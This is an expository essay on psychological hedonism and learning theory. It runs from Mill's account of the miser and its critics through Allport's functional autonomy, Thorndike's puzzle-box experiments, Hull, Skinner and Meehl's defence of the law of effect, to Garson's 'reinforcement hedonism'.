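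Mill had already considered the issue in *A System of Logic* (1843). He imagined someone objecting that, once an action has become pleasant through association, we still do it for an anticipated pleasure, that of the action itself. Mill was willing to grant this, but he said that habit may lead people to keep *desiring* an action after they have stopped enjoying it, and perhaps after they have stopped expecting any pleasure from it. His examples were harmful excess and the moral hero whose satisfaction in doing right is far less than his sufferings. In 1861 he described the same sort of case but attributed it to will.

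The first reading therefore seems right about what Mill called desire in *Utilitarianism*, and the second about what he called a confirmed will. The same miser might save at first to eat, later because he loves to think of his hoard, and finally from a fixed purpose that no longer gives him any joy.

This makes the theory difficult to test. If the depressed miser loses interest in gold, Mill can say that the idea has stopped pleasing him, and if he keeps hoarding, Mill can say that he does so from habit. For the theory to rule anything out, Mill would need a way to recognize a habit other than by the absence of pleasure. We might look at how flexible the miser's behavior is. A habit of putting coins in a chest would explain why he keeps filling it, but not why he learns about foreign bonds when the price of gold falls. If he does this without pleasure, it is hard to call it habit, and he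 seems simply to want to be rich.

### Objections to Mill and some replies

Henry Sidgwick, himself a utilitarian, argued in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that Mill's use of "pleasant" was ambiguous. Mill had written that desiring a thing and finding it pleasant are "two different modes of naming the same psychological fact". Sidgwick replied that this is a tautology if "pleasant" just means attractive to the will. If the word refers to an agreeable feeling, the claim is substantive, but people's experience does not support it, since they often seem to want other things.

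Mill said the matter was a question of fact, to be decided by careful observation of oneself and others, so he did not intend a tautology. Like Bentham, he understood pleasure as a feeling. Some philosophers have since defended a close connection between desire and pleasure without treating pleasure as a feeling. On Chris Heathwood's account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, to be pleased that something is so is to desire it and believe that it is so. The miser who wants gold and believes he has it is therefore pleased. But this doesn't help Mill much, because the pleasure consists partly of the miser's desire and so cannot explain why he has that desire.

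Sidgwick also doubted the associationists' account of how adult desires develop. He thought that young children act more on impulses toward things, and less with pleasure consciously in view, than adults do. He added that even a correct account of where adult desires came from would not tell us what adults desire now. This is fair, but Mill could reply that he had not relied on the history of desires alone, since he also claimed that the adult must find the idea of the object pleasant.

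F. H. Bradley attacked that claim in *Ethical Studies* (1876). He argued that an idea that pleases us need not be an idea of pleasure, and Moore later made the same point with his glass of port. The objection does little harm to Mill's psychology, but it is serious for his ethics, because Mill had said that what people desire for its own sake is our only evidence of what is desirable. If the miser desires money itself, and the pleasantness of the idea only causes his desire, then by Mill's own standard we have evidence that money is desirable as an end.

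Moore's best-known objection to Mill's account, in *Principia Ethica*, was that money cannot be "part" of happiness. Mill had defined happiness as pleasure and the absence of pain. Moore argued that money can cause a pleasant feeling but coins cannot be an ingredient of one, and he mocked the suggestion that they are somehow in the miser's mind. He concluded that Mill had erased the distinction between means and ends, and that having admitted that people want money for itself, Mill should also have admitted that they want something besides pleasure.

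One reply is that Mill was speaking loosely, and that the pleasant awareness of being rich, rather than the money, is part of happiness. Mill did say that people desire virtue for its own sake because "the consciousness of it is a pleasure". This reading removes the absurdity, but it makes money a means again, since its role is to produce the awareness. It also implies that a miser should be content with a lifelong, perfectly convincing illusion of wealth, but a miser who would refuse to exchange his gold for that illusion wants the gold itself.

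In *Happiness, Justice, and Freedom* (1984), Fred Berger argued that Mill thought of happiness as a whole with various elements, some of them essential to any happy human life, rather than as a mere sum of pleasures. On this reading, virtue could literally be part of happiness. However, Mill defined happiness in terms of pleasure, and his conclusion in the chapter appears to depend on that definition.

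John Skorupski, in *John Stuart Mill* (1989), suggested that to want something as part of one's happiness is to want it while thinking of it as enjoyable. A generous man, for example, wants to give a present and delights in the idea of giving it, but he doesn't give it to get that delight. This reading fits what Mill wrote about ideas better than the theory that everyone pursues pleasant feelings, and it explains how he could praise a disinterested love of virtue while claiming that virtue must please those who love it. However, it doesn't rescue his argument that only happiness is desirable, because what the generous man wants is to give the present.

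### Allport's functional autonomy

Mill accepted that a purpose could outlast the pleasure that produced it, but he attributed this to habit. Gordon Allport (1937), in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, argued that adult motives normally become independent of their origins in a similar way. He was arguing against psychologists who traced everything adults want to a few instincts and believed those instincts still supplied all the energy behind it. He complained that in McDougall's system, the enthusiastic collector of bric-a-brac, the kindly old philanthropist and the mother of a large family all draw on the parental instinct.

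Allport held that adult motives are extremely varied and sustain themselves. Each grew out of earlier motives, but any remaining connection to them is "historical, not functional", just as a seed no longer feeds the tree that grew from it. A sailor who first went to sea to earn a living may become a rich banker and still long for the sea. A miser may have learned thrift while poor and become more miserly once the poverty ended.

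Allport took the basic idea from Robert Woodworth, who wrote in 1918 that "mechanisms" could turn into "drives". A mechanism is any course of behavior that achieves something for the animal, and Woodworth thought that people could become interested in the behavior itself. McDougall objected that, if this were so, our most practiced skills should have the greatest driving force. Yet adults rarely walk or get dressed for its own sake. Allport accepted the objection and changed the theory to meet it. He proposed that a skill drives us only while we are still mastering it. A child learning to walk wants to walk, and a new driver wants to drive, but once the skill is automatic it merely serves other purposes. Lasting interests such as science, art and love keep their force because nobody ever completes them.

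Allport's explanation almost reverses Mill's. Mill thought the will to be virtuous becomes independent of pleasure by becoming habitual, whereas Allport thought a perfected habit usually has no motivating force of its own. The miser fits Allport's account rather well, since the work of getting rich is never finished, however much money he has.

Allport's account also points to a gap in the associationists' theory. A dog that has learned to salivate at a bell will stop if the bell rings often enough without food. If money became attractive only through its association with the pleasures it bought, we might expect the attraction to fade in a miser who never buys anything, but Mill said that it often grows. An associationist can answer that the miser renews the association by constantly imagining what he could buy. Allport denied that human motives always need such renewal, and pointed out that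 a single battle or accident can leave someone with a lifelong phobia.

His evidence from animals was weaker. He cited experiments in which rats that had learned a task while hungry often continued to perform it when full, and in which rats kept taking a long path for a time after they had learned a shorter one. In another experiment, Olson painted rats' ears with collodion, an irritant that made them scratch and clean themselves. A month after the experiment began, the rats were still making far more cleaning movements than untreated rats, though no irritation was visible under a microscope. These results show that behavior can outlast its original cause, but habit alone could explain that, so they don't establish that the rats came to want the behavior for itself.

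The research on interrupted tasks is more persuasive. When an experimenter stopped people in the middle of a task, they tended to go back to it, even against considerable opposition. Someone who overcomes obstacles to finish a task seems to want to finish it, and not just to be repeating a movement. This supports Allport's view that an unfinished activity can create a motive, though it doesn't show that the motive would last for years.

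Allport gave pleasure a smaller role in explaining motives than Mill did. Mill held that a new desire begins when its object becomes associated with pleasure or relief from pain, and lasts only while the idea of that object is pleasant. Allport thought a motive could begin in almost anything, including hunger, an insult or a college requirement, and he did not say that it must be pleasant to continue. He concluded that egoism, the view that people ultimately seek only their own good, is either superficial or "a useless redundancy". The charge of redundancy is close to Sidgwick's complaint about tautology.

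But most of Allport's examples show only that a motive has outlived its *original* purpose. The banker no longer needs the sea for his living, but he may still long for it because he loves being at sea, and a hedonist of the present could accept everything Allport says about him. Allport's example of a reluctant mother is harder for a hedonist to explain. At first she looks after her baby out of fear of the law and the neighbors, and with practice the burden becomes a joy. Mill could have explained this change. Many years later the son is a criminal who drains her money and health. She takes no pride in him, and the neighbors criticize her for indulging him, but she still stands by him. Her devotion has survived the loss of almost every pleasure it once gave her, though a hedonist may still say that abandoning him would hurt her more.

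## The law of effect and the removal of foresight

A child who tells the truth to avoid a scolding, as in Mill's account of virtue, must already expect the scolding. Spencer and Bain wanted to explain a more basic kind of learning, in which an animal or a baby picks up a useful movement without knowing beforehand that it will be useful.

### Movements that succeed by accident

Spencer imagined a creature that puts out its head to seize prey just beyond its reach and keeps missing. Any strong nervous discharge also spills over into muscles not involved in the task, and on one attempt this overflow happens to move the whole body forward, so the creature catches its prey. Pleasant sensations follow at once, along with a rush of nervous energy toward the organs of eating. Spencer thought this rush draws energy through the channels that produced the accidental lunge and makes them easier to use.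 When prey next appears at that distance, the creature is more likely to lunge, and after enough repetitions the movement becomes fixed.

The theory works only if pleasure tends to accompany the right movements. Spencer's explanation, as Postman summarized it, was that natural selection had linked the pleasant with the beneficial and the unpleasant with the injurious.

Bain described a baby with a lump of sugar in its mouth. If the baby does nothing, the sugar melts away. But if its tongue happens to press the lump against the roof of its mouth, the baby tastes more sweetness, and the added pleasure keeps the tongue pressing. Suppose the baby was also moving its fingers. The pleasure might keep the fingers moving for a moment too, but moving them brings no more sweetness, so that movement stops. With repetition, the taste of sugar becomes enough to start the tongue pressing.

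Both writers kept some role for awareness. Spencer thought animals could learn in this way only once they were conscious enough to perceive the connection between a movement and its immediate effect. Bain thought the idea of a pleasure, as well as the pleasure itself, could come to prompt the successful movement. But he treated action for a prospective pleasure as a complication that arises only after a baby has acquired some simple movements by accident.

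Spencer and Bain were guessing about the physiology. Both supposed that pleasure comes with heightened nervous activity, and Bain thought that pain comes with reduced activity, but Postman found no evidence for this and pointed out that intense pain may well increase it. Spencer also left it unclear whether pleasure contributes anything, since the rush of energy opens the channels and the pleasant feeling might only accompany it, as in Troland's theory.

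### Cats in boxes

When Edward Thorndike began his research in the 1890s, much of what people claimed to know about animal minds came from anecdotes. The naturalist George Romanes had collected reports of cats that opened latched doors, and he thought such a cat must reason, "If a hand can do it, why not a paw?" In *Animal Intelligence*, Thorndike (1911) complained that most books on the subject were "a eulogy of animals". He wrote that dogs get lost hundreds of times and nobody tells a scientific magazine, but a dog that finds its way from Brooklyn to Yonkers becomes famous. He decided to watch from the beginning as animals learned to open doors, and first published the results in 1898.

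Thorndike shut a hungry young cat in a box about 20 inches long and 12 inches high, with food outside where the cat could see it. The cat could open the door by a simple act, such as clawing down a loop of wire, turning a wooden button or pressing a lever. In one box the string that pulled the bolt ran out of sight. He timed each escape and then put the cat back for another trial. If it had not escaped after ten or fifteen minutes, he usually took it out and gave it no food.

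Most of his dozen cats behaved alike. They squeezed at every gap, bit the bars and clawed at anything loose, sometimes for eight or ten minutes without a pause, and paid little attention to the food. Eventually a paw caught the loop. In a box with a loop at the front, cat 12 took 160 seconds to escape the first time, then 30, 90, 60, 15 and 28 seconds. Its first six escapes averaged 64 seconds, the next six 20, the six after that 10, and the last six 7.

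Thorndike argued from the shape of such records that the cats had not reasoned. If a cat suddenly understood a complicated latch, its escape times should drop sharply and stay low. Across scores of cases, he found such a drop only where the required act was so simple that one success might have been enough to establish it. Two cats escaped several times from a box with a thumb latch and later failed to escape at all. He concluded that the pleasure of success had "stamped in" the impulse that worked while the useless ones faded, and that the falling times reflected "the wearing smooth of a path in the brain".

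In another box, which had no mechanism to work, Thorndike let some cats out whenever they licked themselves and others whenever they scratched themselves. The cats had nothing to figure out, because neither act has a sensible connection with an opening door, but they soon learned to lick or scratch as soon as he put them in. He also found that he could not teach a cat to use the thumb latch by pressing the latch with its paw. This fits his view that the animal learns an impulse to move rather than a fact about latches, though a cat whose paw someone is holding may not be attending to the latch.

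These experiments are good evidence against the kind of reasoning Romanes described, but weaker evidence against expectation. A cat could gradually come to expect fish after clawing a loop without any idea of how the loop works, just as most people expect a light to come on when they press a switch. Some of Thorndike's own observations favor the view that the animals expected food. Two quiet cats hardly struggled until he had let them out and fed them a few times, after which they tried to get out whenever he put them in. The dogs he tested stayed at the front of the box, near the food, and he wrote of the typical dog that "he wants to get to the food, not out of the box".

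### The law of 1911

The phrase "law of effect" first appeared in print in 1905, some years after the experiments, according to Eliot Hearst's *After the Puzzle Boxes* (1999). Thorndike stated the law in its best-known form in 1911. It held that when an animal makes several responses to the same situation, those accompanied or closely followed by satisfaction become more firmly connected with the situation, other things being equal, and so are more likely when it recurs. Discomfort weakens a connection in the same way, and greater satisfaction or discomfort produces a greater change. A second law, the law of exercise, held that repetition alone also strengthens connections.

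Satisfaction has to come soon after an act to strengthen it. Thorndike described four boxes in which turning a button would open the door after 1, 5, 50 and 500 seconds. He expected a cat to learn fastest in the first and almost certainly never in the last. Escape also strengthens an act less if the cat is mainly doing something else, as when it nudges the button with its nose while busily clawing at a gap.

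In 1898 Thorndike wrote that pleasure stamps in the successful impulse. He later defined a satisfying state of affairs as "one which the animal does nothing to avoid", and which it often acts to attain and preserve. A discomforting state is one it commonly avoids and abandons. An observer can apply these definitions without knowing what the animal feels. The phrase "does nothing to avoid" is too broad by itself, since a cat also does nothing to avoid the color of the wall, so the definition of a satisfying state must depend mainly on what the animal acts to attain and preserve.

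Thorndike went further and provisionally suggested that each nerve cell keeps the connections that favor its other life processes, such as taking in food, and weakens those that hinder them. He wrote that "the learning of an animal is an instinct of its neurones". This would explain why animals often learn things that are bad for them. Morphine harms the body, but Thorndike supposed that it does the nerve cells no harm at the time, so a person can learn to take it. On this hypothesis, a condition of the cells strengthens a response, and we need not mention pleasure.

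Thorndike also denied that foresight can produce action on its own. Many psychologists believed that the idea of an act, or of its result, tends by itself to produce the act. He replied that an idea leads to an act only if instinct or earlier learning has connected them. He did not deny that people have such ideas. A man who sees others take off their hats in church may think of doing the same and then do it, but only because the laws of habit have connected that thought with that movement. Hearst relates that Thorndike, in his 1912 presidential address to the American Psychological Association, made fun of the notion that the idea of a sneeze could cause a sneeze.

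In Bentham's account, the thought of being burned moves a man to run from a fire because of the pain he expects. Thorndike could accept that the man has this thought, but would treat it as one more stimulus, like the smell of smoke. Its influence would depend on which responses instinct and past satisfaction had attached to it.

Hearst stressed that in Thorndike's theory satisfaction is not part of what the animal learns. Like a catalyst, it strengthens the bond between a situation and a response without becoming part of it. The cat doesn't associate the loop with fish or clawing with freedom, so it doesn't need to expect either outcome. Loosely speaking, it comes to feel an urge to claw when it is in the box.

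### Thorndike's experiments on people

Thorndike returned to learning around 1930, mostly with human subjects, and changed his mind about repetition. He asked blindfolded people to draw hundreds of four-inch lines without telling them how long each line was. If repetition strengthens a response, they should have drawn their most common lengths more and more often, but they did not. They did improve when he told them the lengths. He concluded that repetition mattered little apart from the effects of the response.

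Thorndike also gave up the half of the law that concerned discomfort. In one kind of experiment, chicks chose among three alleys. One led to a minute of food and company, and the other two led to thirty seconds of confinement in a small space. The reward made a choice more likely to be repeated, but the punishment seemed to have little effect. However, the punishment was mild compared with the reward. Thorndike's son Robert, who ran many of these trials, recalled that the chicks were often reluctant to enter any alley just after a punishment, and that nobody counted these refusals. Other researchers showed that punishment could be quite effective. Still, if Thorndike had been right, pain would have had little direct power over learning, leaving pleasure as the only one of Bentham's two masters to control it directly.

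Other studies addressed foresight more directly. Thorndike asked people to choose the card with the longer lines, although the lines were equal, and said "right" whenever they chose a card with an irrelevant mark, such as a small inkblot. Even people who insisted they were judging only by length came to choose the marked cards more often. Robert Thorndike bought hundreds of Christmas cards for a similar experiment, in which the experimenter agreed with people's taste whenever they preferred a card with gold on it, and many came to choose gold consistently. If these people did not notice the connection, approval changed their choices without their expecting it to. But it is hard to establish that someone noticed nothing, and Hearst wrote that researchers now seriously question whether people learn without awareness in many such experiments.

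### Hull's habits and drives

A cat that has just eaten may ignore a loop it has clawed down twenty times. The law of effect explains how the connection grew but not why the cat acts on it only on some days. Clark Hull tried to explain both in *Principles of Behavior* (1943).

Hull replaced satisfaction with the reduction of a need. An animal is in need when it lacks something it requires to survive, such as food, or is far from the best level of it, as when it is too cold. Under Hull's law of reinforcement, if an animal responds during or shortly after a stimulus, and the nerve signals that accompany a need then diminish, that stimulus becomes more likely to produce that response. People can also learn from praise or money, which meet no bodily need. Hull explained this by supposing that anything that regularly accompanies the reduction of a need acquires some of the same power to strengthen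 responses.

He called the strength of the learned connection habit strength. Each reinforced trial increases it by a fixed fraction of the amount remaining to a maximum. If the maximum is 100 and the fraction is one tenth, habit strength will be 10 after one trial, 19 after two, about 27 after three and about 65 after ten. This gives the familiar pattern in which progress is quick at first and then slows.

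Drive is the energizing effect of a need, and Hull multiplied the two:

tendency to respond = habit strength × drive

Suppose one rat has a habit strength of 65 and another has 19. If both are very hungry, with a drive of 0.9 on an imaginary scale from 0 to 1, their tendencies to press a lever will be about 59 and 17. If both have nearly eaten their fill and drive is 0.1, the tendencies will be 6.5 and 1.9. The better-trained rat has forgotten nothing, but its training now makes little difference. If drive were zero, neither rat would press.

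The formula explains why hunger matters without supposing that the rat wants food. Drive is a general push that isn't directed at anything in particular. Hull added that a need also produces sensations, which can serve as stimuli, so a rat may learn to turn left when hungry and right when thirsty. But a sensation of hunger is not a thought of food. The formula therefore predicts no immediate drop in pressing when a rat has come to find sugar repellent, as long as drive is unchanged.

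### Skinner and consequences already past

B. F. Skinner also studied animals that earned food by pressing levers, and he told Thorndike in a 1939 letter that he had been "merely carrying on your puzzle box experiments". He was less interested than Hull in what goes on inside the animal, and preferred to talk about how much it had eaten and when, rather than infer a drive as Hull did.

In *Science and Human Behavior* (1953), Skinner proposed to remove foresight from our ordinary explanations of what people do. Instead of saying that people act for the sake of future consequences, he suggested, we should say that they act because of the consequences that followed similar behavior in the past. His example was a person looking for a pair of glasses. Finding the glasses later cannot cause the search, and they may never turn up. But we can say that looking in such places has turned up glasses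 before, and that the person will stop looking once the glasses appear.

This resembles Troland's argument against final causes, and McDougall's answer to Troland applies here too. Skinner had another reason for leaving expectations out: he thought inner states were of no use for predicting or changing behavior, though he did not deny that they exist. If we explain a search by an expectation, we then have to explain the expectation by what happened on earlier occasions.

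The difficulty is deciding which earlier behavior counts as "similar". Suppose a woman reads that a store is about to go bankrupt and, for the first time, hurries out to spend a gift card. We could find similar episodes in her past, such as times when she acted quickly on bad news and was glad of it, but we choose those episodes because we already know what she is trying to do. Without that knowledge, it would be hard to say whether her past should lead her to spend the card, keep it or throw it away. The problem hardly arises for a rat with a single lever, because one press is much like another.

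### Effects that seem to work backward

A cat has finished clawing the loop by the time it eats its fish. Critics of the law of effect asked how satisfaction could strengthen a response that was already over. Thorndike replied that the brain activity that accompanies a response persists for a while, and that satisfaction acts on what remains of it. Hull similarly held that a stimulus leaves a trace in the nervous system for a short time after it ends. On this account, satisfaction does not work backward, because it occurs while the trace it affects still exists.

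The reply also explains why timing matters. If the trace fades, a cat should learn far more when the door opens after one second than when it opens after 500. But the importance of timing had suggested the trace in the first place, so it is not independent evidence. Nobody at the time could find the trace in a brain, and Postman wrote that such explanations "can be called neither right nor wrong". People can also bridge a long delay by remembering what they did and thinking about it when the result arrives.

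Skinner gave a simpler answer in 1953. He agreed that a reinforcer cannot change the response it follows, because that response has already occurred. Instead, it changes the probability of future responses of the same kind. This answer is enough for predicting behavior, but it does not explain how the brain produces the change.

Some psychologists kept the law's predictions but gave up the idea of strengthening a past connection. One of them, H. L. Hollingworth, held that a child who has touched a flame avoids it because the flame now looks different. It used to be "flame plus curiosity" and has become "flame plus fear". This avoids the difficulty but changes the theory, because the child now draws back from a present fear at the sight of the flame, not because of the past pain.

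### The charge of circularity

The second objection concerns how we know what satisfies an animal. If we say that a cat learned to claw the loop because escape was satisfying, and our only evidence that escape was satisfying is that the cat learned, we have explained nothing. Postman thought the law was in danger of this and parodied it as "The animal does what it does because it does it," though he admitted that the parody was not entirely fair.

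Thorndike's definition gives a partial answer, because we can test whether an animal seeks and keeps a state separately from whether that state strengthens earlier responses. We could first observe that a cat runs to fish and stays with it, and then predict that the cat will learn to claw a loop when fish is the reward. Postman complained that Thorndike and his colleagues had made no serious effort to do this. For example, they took for granted that the word "right" satisfies people. Thorndike later attributed learning to an "O.K. reaction", an unknown response of nerve cells that confirms a connection. This reaction had no measurable properties, so psychologists could not infer that it had occurred until they had seen the learning.

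Skinner defined a reinforcer as a stimulus that strengthens the response before it. This looks even more circular, but Paul Meehl defended such definitions in *On the Circularity of the Law of Effect* (1950). He pointed out that we can measure whether a response has grown stronger without using the idea of reinforcement, so the definition does not define the word in terms of itself. No one was assuming the law in order to prove it, either, but the real worry was that the law seemed to follow from the definition and so to give us no information about the world.

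Meehl answered with an imaginary experiment. A scientist from Mars, who has never felt a need or a satisfaction, watches a rat run repeatedly through a T-shaped maze. At first the rat turns left and right about equally often, but eventually it turns right almost every time. The Martian wonders whether something that follows a right turn caused the change, and lists the candidates. After turning right, the rat is nearer to a green wall, the North Pole and a dynamo across the campus. It has twisted its body to the right, it is in a box with knots in the wood, and it finds a cup of sunflower seeds.

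The Martian varies these things one at a time with other rats. Changing the wall, the direction or the box makes no difference, but without the seeds no preference develops. The seeds also work much better if the rat has not eaten for some time. The Martian can now state a law about one situation, that sunflower seeds strengthen right turns in hungry rats. He then introduces the word "reinforcer" for any stimulus that strengthens at least one response, though applying it to the seeds so far adds nothing to what he has found.

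Next he tries a different response, one that he knows rats can learn without seeds. Suppose he has seen thirsty rats learn to press a lever for water. He now predicts that hungry rats will learn to press it for sunflower seeds. This prediction doesn't follow from the definition, which required only that the seeds strengthen one response, and they had already strengthened turning right. The prediction could be false, since the rats might ignore the lever. If they learn to press it, the seeds explain the learning in the way a hidden spring explains why a door keeps closing.

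Meehl used the name Weak Law of Effect for the generalization that every reinforcer will strengthen any response the animal can learn. He allowed for exceptions that we can explain. For example, it would be very hard to teach a starving cat to carry a piece of fresh liver across a room and put it in a box, even with food as the reward, because the cat would eat the liver. The Strong Law of Effect is the bolder claim that an animal never learns to do something more readily unless it receives a reinforcer of this general kind. Meehl argued that experiments could show either law to be false, but he did not argue that either was true.

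This answer seems right, but we can't use Meehl's law to predict in advance which things will be reinforcers. He mentioned preliminary experiments in which the click of an empty food dispenser reinforced the behavior of rats that had never had a chance to associate it with food, which surprised him and his colleagues. Researchers have to discover each such reinforcer by trying it, and only then can they predict what it will do elsewhere. Meehl accepted this as normal in science. He observed that physicists could not have predicted from Newton's definition of force that an electric current would move a compass needle.

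The Weak Law also leaves out much of how a reward changes behavior. Thorndike's cats learned to lick themselves to get out, but with practice the lick dwindled to a turn of the head and one or two movements of the tongue. If he did not open the door after this, the cat did not try again at once, whereas it would have with a latch. Food and escape strengthened both responses, but in different ways, and Thorndike admitted he did not know why.

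### Whether the law is still hedonistic

In 1930, McDougall included Thorndike among the hedonists of the past. The description fits Thorndike's 1898 work, in which he wrote that pleasure stamps in the successful impulse. It fits his 1911 law only if the states that animals seek and preserve strengthen responses *because* those states are pleasant, which the law does not require. Thorndike later disclaimed hedonism and described the O.K. reaction as independent of sensory pleasure.

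Other psychologists kept pleasure in their theories. O. H. Mowrer held that satisfaction, pleasure and the reduction of a drive were "strictly equivalent". In Hull's theory a response grows stronger when a need diminishes, so if Mowrer was right, pleasure strengthens the response. Postman noted that pleasure has a different role here than it had for the classical hedonists, who thought that the prospect of pleasure moves people. In Mowrer's theory tension or discomfort moves the animal, and pleasure comes afterwards, when the tension falls and the animal learns. Equating pleasure with drive reduction also looks doubtful as a claim about feeling, since people often enjoy a growing appetite or the suspense of a game.

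Postman thought that without a link to pleasure, the law loses much of its force and amounts to the truism that what follows a response somehow affects later responses. Meehl's example shows that this is too pessimistic, because the Martian can make risky predictions without knowing anything about pleasure. Meehl admitted that even the most sophisticated theorists of reinforcement probably kept "a remnant of hedonism" in their thinking when they talked about rewards. But he thought they could use associations with pleasure to arrive at their ideas and then leave those associations out of the theory.

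Meehl's version keeps a pattern of explanation that hedonists had used before. Some consequences of an action make an animal likelier to repeat it, and the same consequences do this for many different actions. Skinner wrote in *Reflections on Behaviorism and Society* (1978) that philosophies of hedonism had foreshadowed the way consequences select what an individual does. Edwin Guthrie's learning principle, which he stated in 1952, does not fit the hedonists' pattern. It holds that a movement tends to recur when the combination of stimuli that accompanied it before recurs, and Guthrie noted that it did not mention reinforcement or "pleasant effects". He thought food and freedom affected what a cat learned in a puzzle box mainly because escape took the cat away before it could learn to do anything else there.

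Meehl's law does not specify whether reinforcers work by being pleasant, so it may describe a hedonism of the past or only something that resembles one. To find out, we would have to look for things that reinforce behavior without being pleasant and for pleasures that do not reinforce it. This would require a measure of pleasure that doesn't depend on what the animal learns.

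## Desires kept alive by pleasure but not aimed at it

Thorndike and Hull explained how responses grow stronger, and Garson applied the same idea to desires. Suppose a man wants his sister to recover from an illness. His desire may be only for her recovery, even if it would fade over time without some pleasure connected with it.

Garson's two types of hedonism concern different questions. Inferential hedonism concerns what desires are for, and holds that all ultimate desires are for one's own pleasure or freedom from pain. On this view, the man wants his sister to recover only because he believes that her recovery will please him or spare him grief. Garson calls it inferential because the man arrives at this desire by something like an inference, from a desire for pleasure and a belief about how to get it. Philosophers usually mean this traditional theory when they discuss psychological hedonism.

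Reinforcement hedonism holds that ultimate desires may be for anything, but persist only because they are associated with pleasure. For example, a man may care about his sister for her own sake, and he doesn't need to believe that this desire is associated with pleasure. The theory doesn't cover instrumental desires, which depend on beliefs instead.

Garson compared the process to natural selection. At any time a person has a "population" of ultimate desires, some perhaps innate and others acquired. Those associated with pleasure survive and the rest disappear, though he admitted the comparison is imperfect because desires don't reproduce. Gay and Mill used pleasure to explain how the love of money begins. In Garson's theory it could begin in any way, but it lasts only if pleasure sustains it.

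### Getting what one wants and imagining it

The simplest way a desire can be associated with pleasure is that satisfying it brings pleasure, as when someone who wants to swim goes swimming every week and enjoys it. If this were the only way, the theory would be hard to believe, because people can keep a desire all their lives without satisfying it. Garson's examples are a desire for world peace and a monk's desire for sex.

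Garson therefore added that a person can get pleasure merely from imagining that a desire has come true. The monk never has sex, but he enjoys imagining it, and this enjoyment keeps the desire alive. Garson called this a "virtual reinforcement scheme".

Hedonism of the past also allows someone to want a thing while expecting not to enjoy it. A man may enjoy thinking about revenge for years while knowing that carrying it out would probably be unpleasant. Inferential hedonism has more trouble explaining his desire, though its defenders could say that he hopes to be rid of his anger. Garson also mentioned some patients with Parkinson's disease who take L-DOPA and seem compulsively to want more of it, although they don't greatly enjoy it and may realize this. But he knew of no well-documented case of a person who strongly wanted something while expecting no pleasure from it at all, and he thought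 only such a case would decisively refute inferential hedonism.

The monk may be a harder case than Garson allowed. If he is ashamed of his thoughts about sex, they may bring him more misery than pleasure, and the theory seems to predict that his desire will fade. Many people who have fought such a desire would say that theirs did not fade. Garson could answer that the pleasure comes first and the shame comes later, when it has less effect, just as a door that opened late had little effect on Thorndike's cats. But he gave no rule for weighing the pleasures associated with a desire against the pains.

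Mill's remark that people desire a thing in proportion to how pleasant they find the idea of it sounds similar to Garson's theory, but Mill was referring to present pleasure. In Garson's theory, earlier pleasures have sustained the desire, so it could outlast them for a while. Mill's remark implies that the depressed miser would want gold less at once, while Garson's theory implies only that he would lose interest before long.

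### LaFollette's vegetarian

Garson credited the idea to the philosopher Hugh LaFollette. In *The Truth in Psychological Egoism* (1988), LaFollette rejected egoism but thought it contained a "germ of truth". Like Feinberg, he argued that being pleased by the result of an action does not make pleasure its motive. For example, a woman who cooks a special meal to make her husband happy would have cooked it even if she had known that it would bring her no satisfaction this once.

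Hedonism is partly right, in that people do not *continue* to do things that never satisfy them. LaFollette imagined a meat-eater who becomes convinced that eating meat is wrong and gives it up, although she likes the taste. At first she acts from duty and has to force herself. If she keeps going, the new diet will probably come to seem normal and she will enjoy it. LaFollette predicted that if it never satisfies her directly, she will go back to meat and either feel guilty or persuade herself that the arguments were wrong.

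He explained pleasure as a result of habit, quoting the philosopher John Dewey's claim that almost any activity becomes pleasant to do and unpleasant to give up once it is a habit. Mill, by contrast, had used habit to explain why people persist after the pleasure has gone.

LaFollette wrote about activities and satisfaction, whereas Garson's thesis concerns desires and pleasure. LaFollette's thesis is also easier to test, because he thought that satisfaction in doing the right thing would probably not sustain the diet by itself for long. A woman who has missed bacon every day for thirty years and still refuses it on principle would count against him. Garson could say that she enjoys the thought of living up to her principles, and that this is enough to sustain her desire to refuse bacon.

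### What the pleasure strengthens

In Thorndike's law, satisfaction strengthens a bond between a situation and a response, whereas in Garson's theory pleasure strengthens an ultimate desire, which may lead to different responses on different days. Suppose a woman serves soup at a homeless shelter every Tuesday and enjoys it. On Thorndike's account, her enjoyment makes her more likely to go in and pick up a ladle when she sees the shelter on a Tuesday. If the shelter closes, the law gives no particular reason to expect her to do anything for homeless people elsewhere. On Garson's account, the pleasure may have strengthened a desire to help homeless people. This desire can combine with her beliefs to produce new instrumental desires, so she may send money to another charity or complain to the city council, even if she has never done either before.

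This makes it easier to explain new behavior. Skinner had to say which of a person's earlier actions were "similar" to the present one, which was hard to do without knowing what the person was trying to achieve. Garson can refer to the person's aim directly.

A related problem is determining which desire the pleasure strengthens. The woman at the shelter may also want to see her friends there, to be thanked, or to get out of the house, and a pleasant Tuesday satisfies all these desires at once. Garson would presumably answer that, over many occasions, each desire is strengthened according to how often pleasure has followed its satisfaction. If she still enjoys the work when her friends are away and nobody thanks her, the pleasure is associated with helping. This is plausible, but it requires the mind to match pleasures to desires fairly exactly, and Garson did not describe how it does this.

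### Whether it deserves the name

Garson thought his theory could satisfy both sides of the old debate. He agreed with Butler that people want things other than pleasure for their own sake and that pleasure usually comes from getting them, but he also agreed with Bentham that pleasure and pain govern all human motives, however noble.

This reconciles Butler with Bentham's famous sentence better than with Bentham's theory that every motive comes from the *prospect* of some pleasure or pain. Reinforcement hedonism contradicts that theory. Butler and Bentham disagreed about whether people ever ultimately want anything except pleasure, and Garson sided with Butler.

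Garson argued that the theory still counts as hedonism because hedonists share the intuition that pleasure is somehow "behind" all our motives, and it can be behind them either as their aim or as what maintains them. More precisely, he called a theory hedonistic if it implies that a person would lose a desire if its link to pleasure, or the link the person believes in, were broken. Both of his theories meet this condition. The name also has a precedent in the "hedonism of the past" that McDougall and Troland discussed, so Garson was not extending the word's meaning very far. But anyone who rejects hedonism because it makes people out to be selfish has little reason to object to reinforcement hedonism, since it allows a person's ultimate desires to be entirely unselfish.

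### Whether it is trivially true

The philosopher Armin Schulz suggested to Garson that the theory might be empty, because a reinforcement hedonist could use "pleasure" as a name for whatever maintains ultimate desires, and then nothing could count against the theory. Critics of the law of effect had made much the same complaint about "satisfaction".

Garson conceded that the objection had some merit because he had no precise definition of pleasure, and he expected neuroscience to supply one. He denied that the theory was a tautology, since we can conceive of a desire maintained by something other than pleasure. His example came from the neuroscientist Kent Berridge, who distinguishes "liking" a thing from "wanting" it and has found partly different brain mechanisms for each. Berridge hypothesizes that repeated use of a drug makes the wanting system oversensitive to it, so an addict may keep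 craving the drug long after the pleasure has declined.

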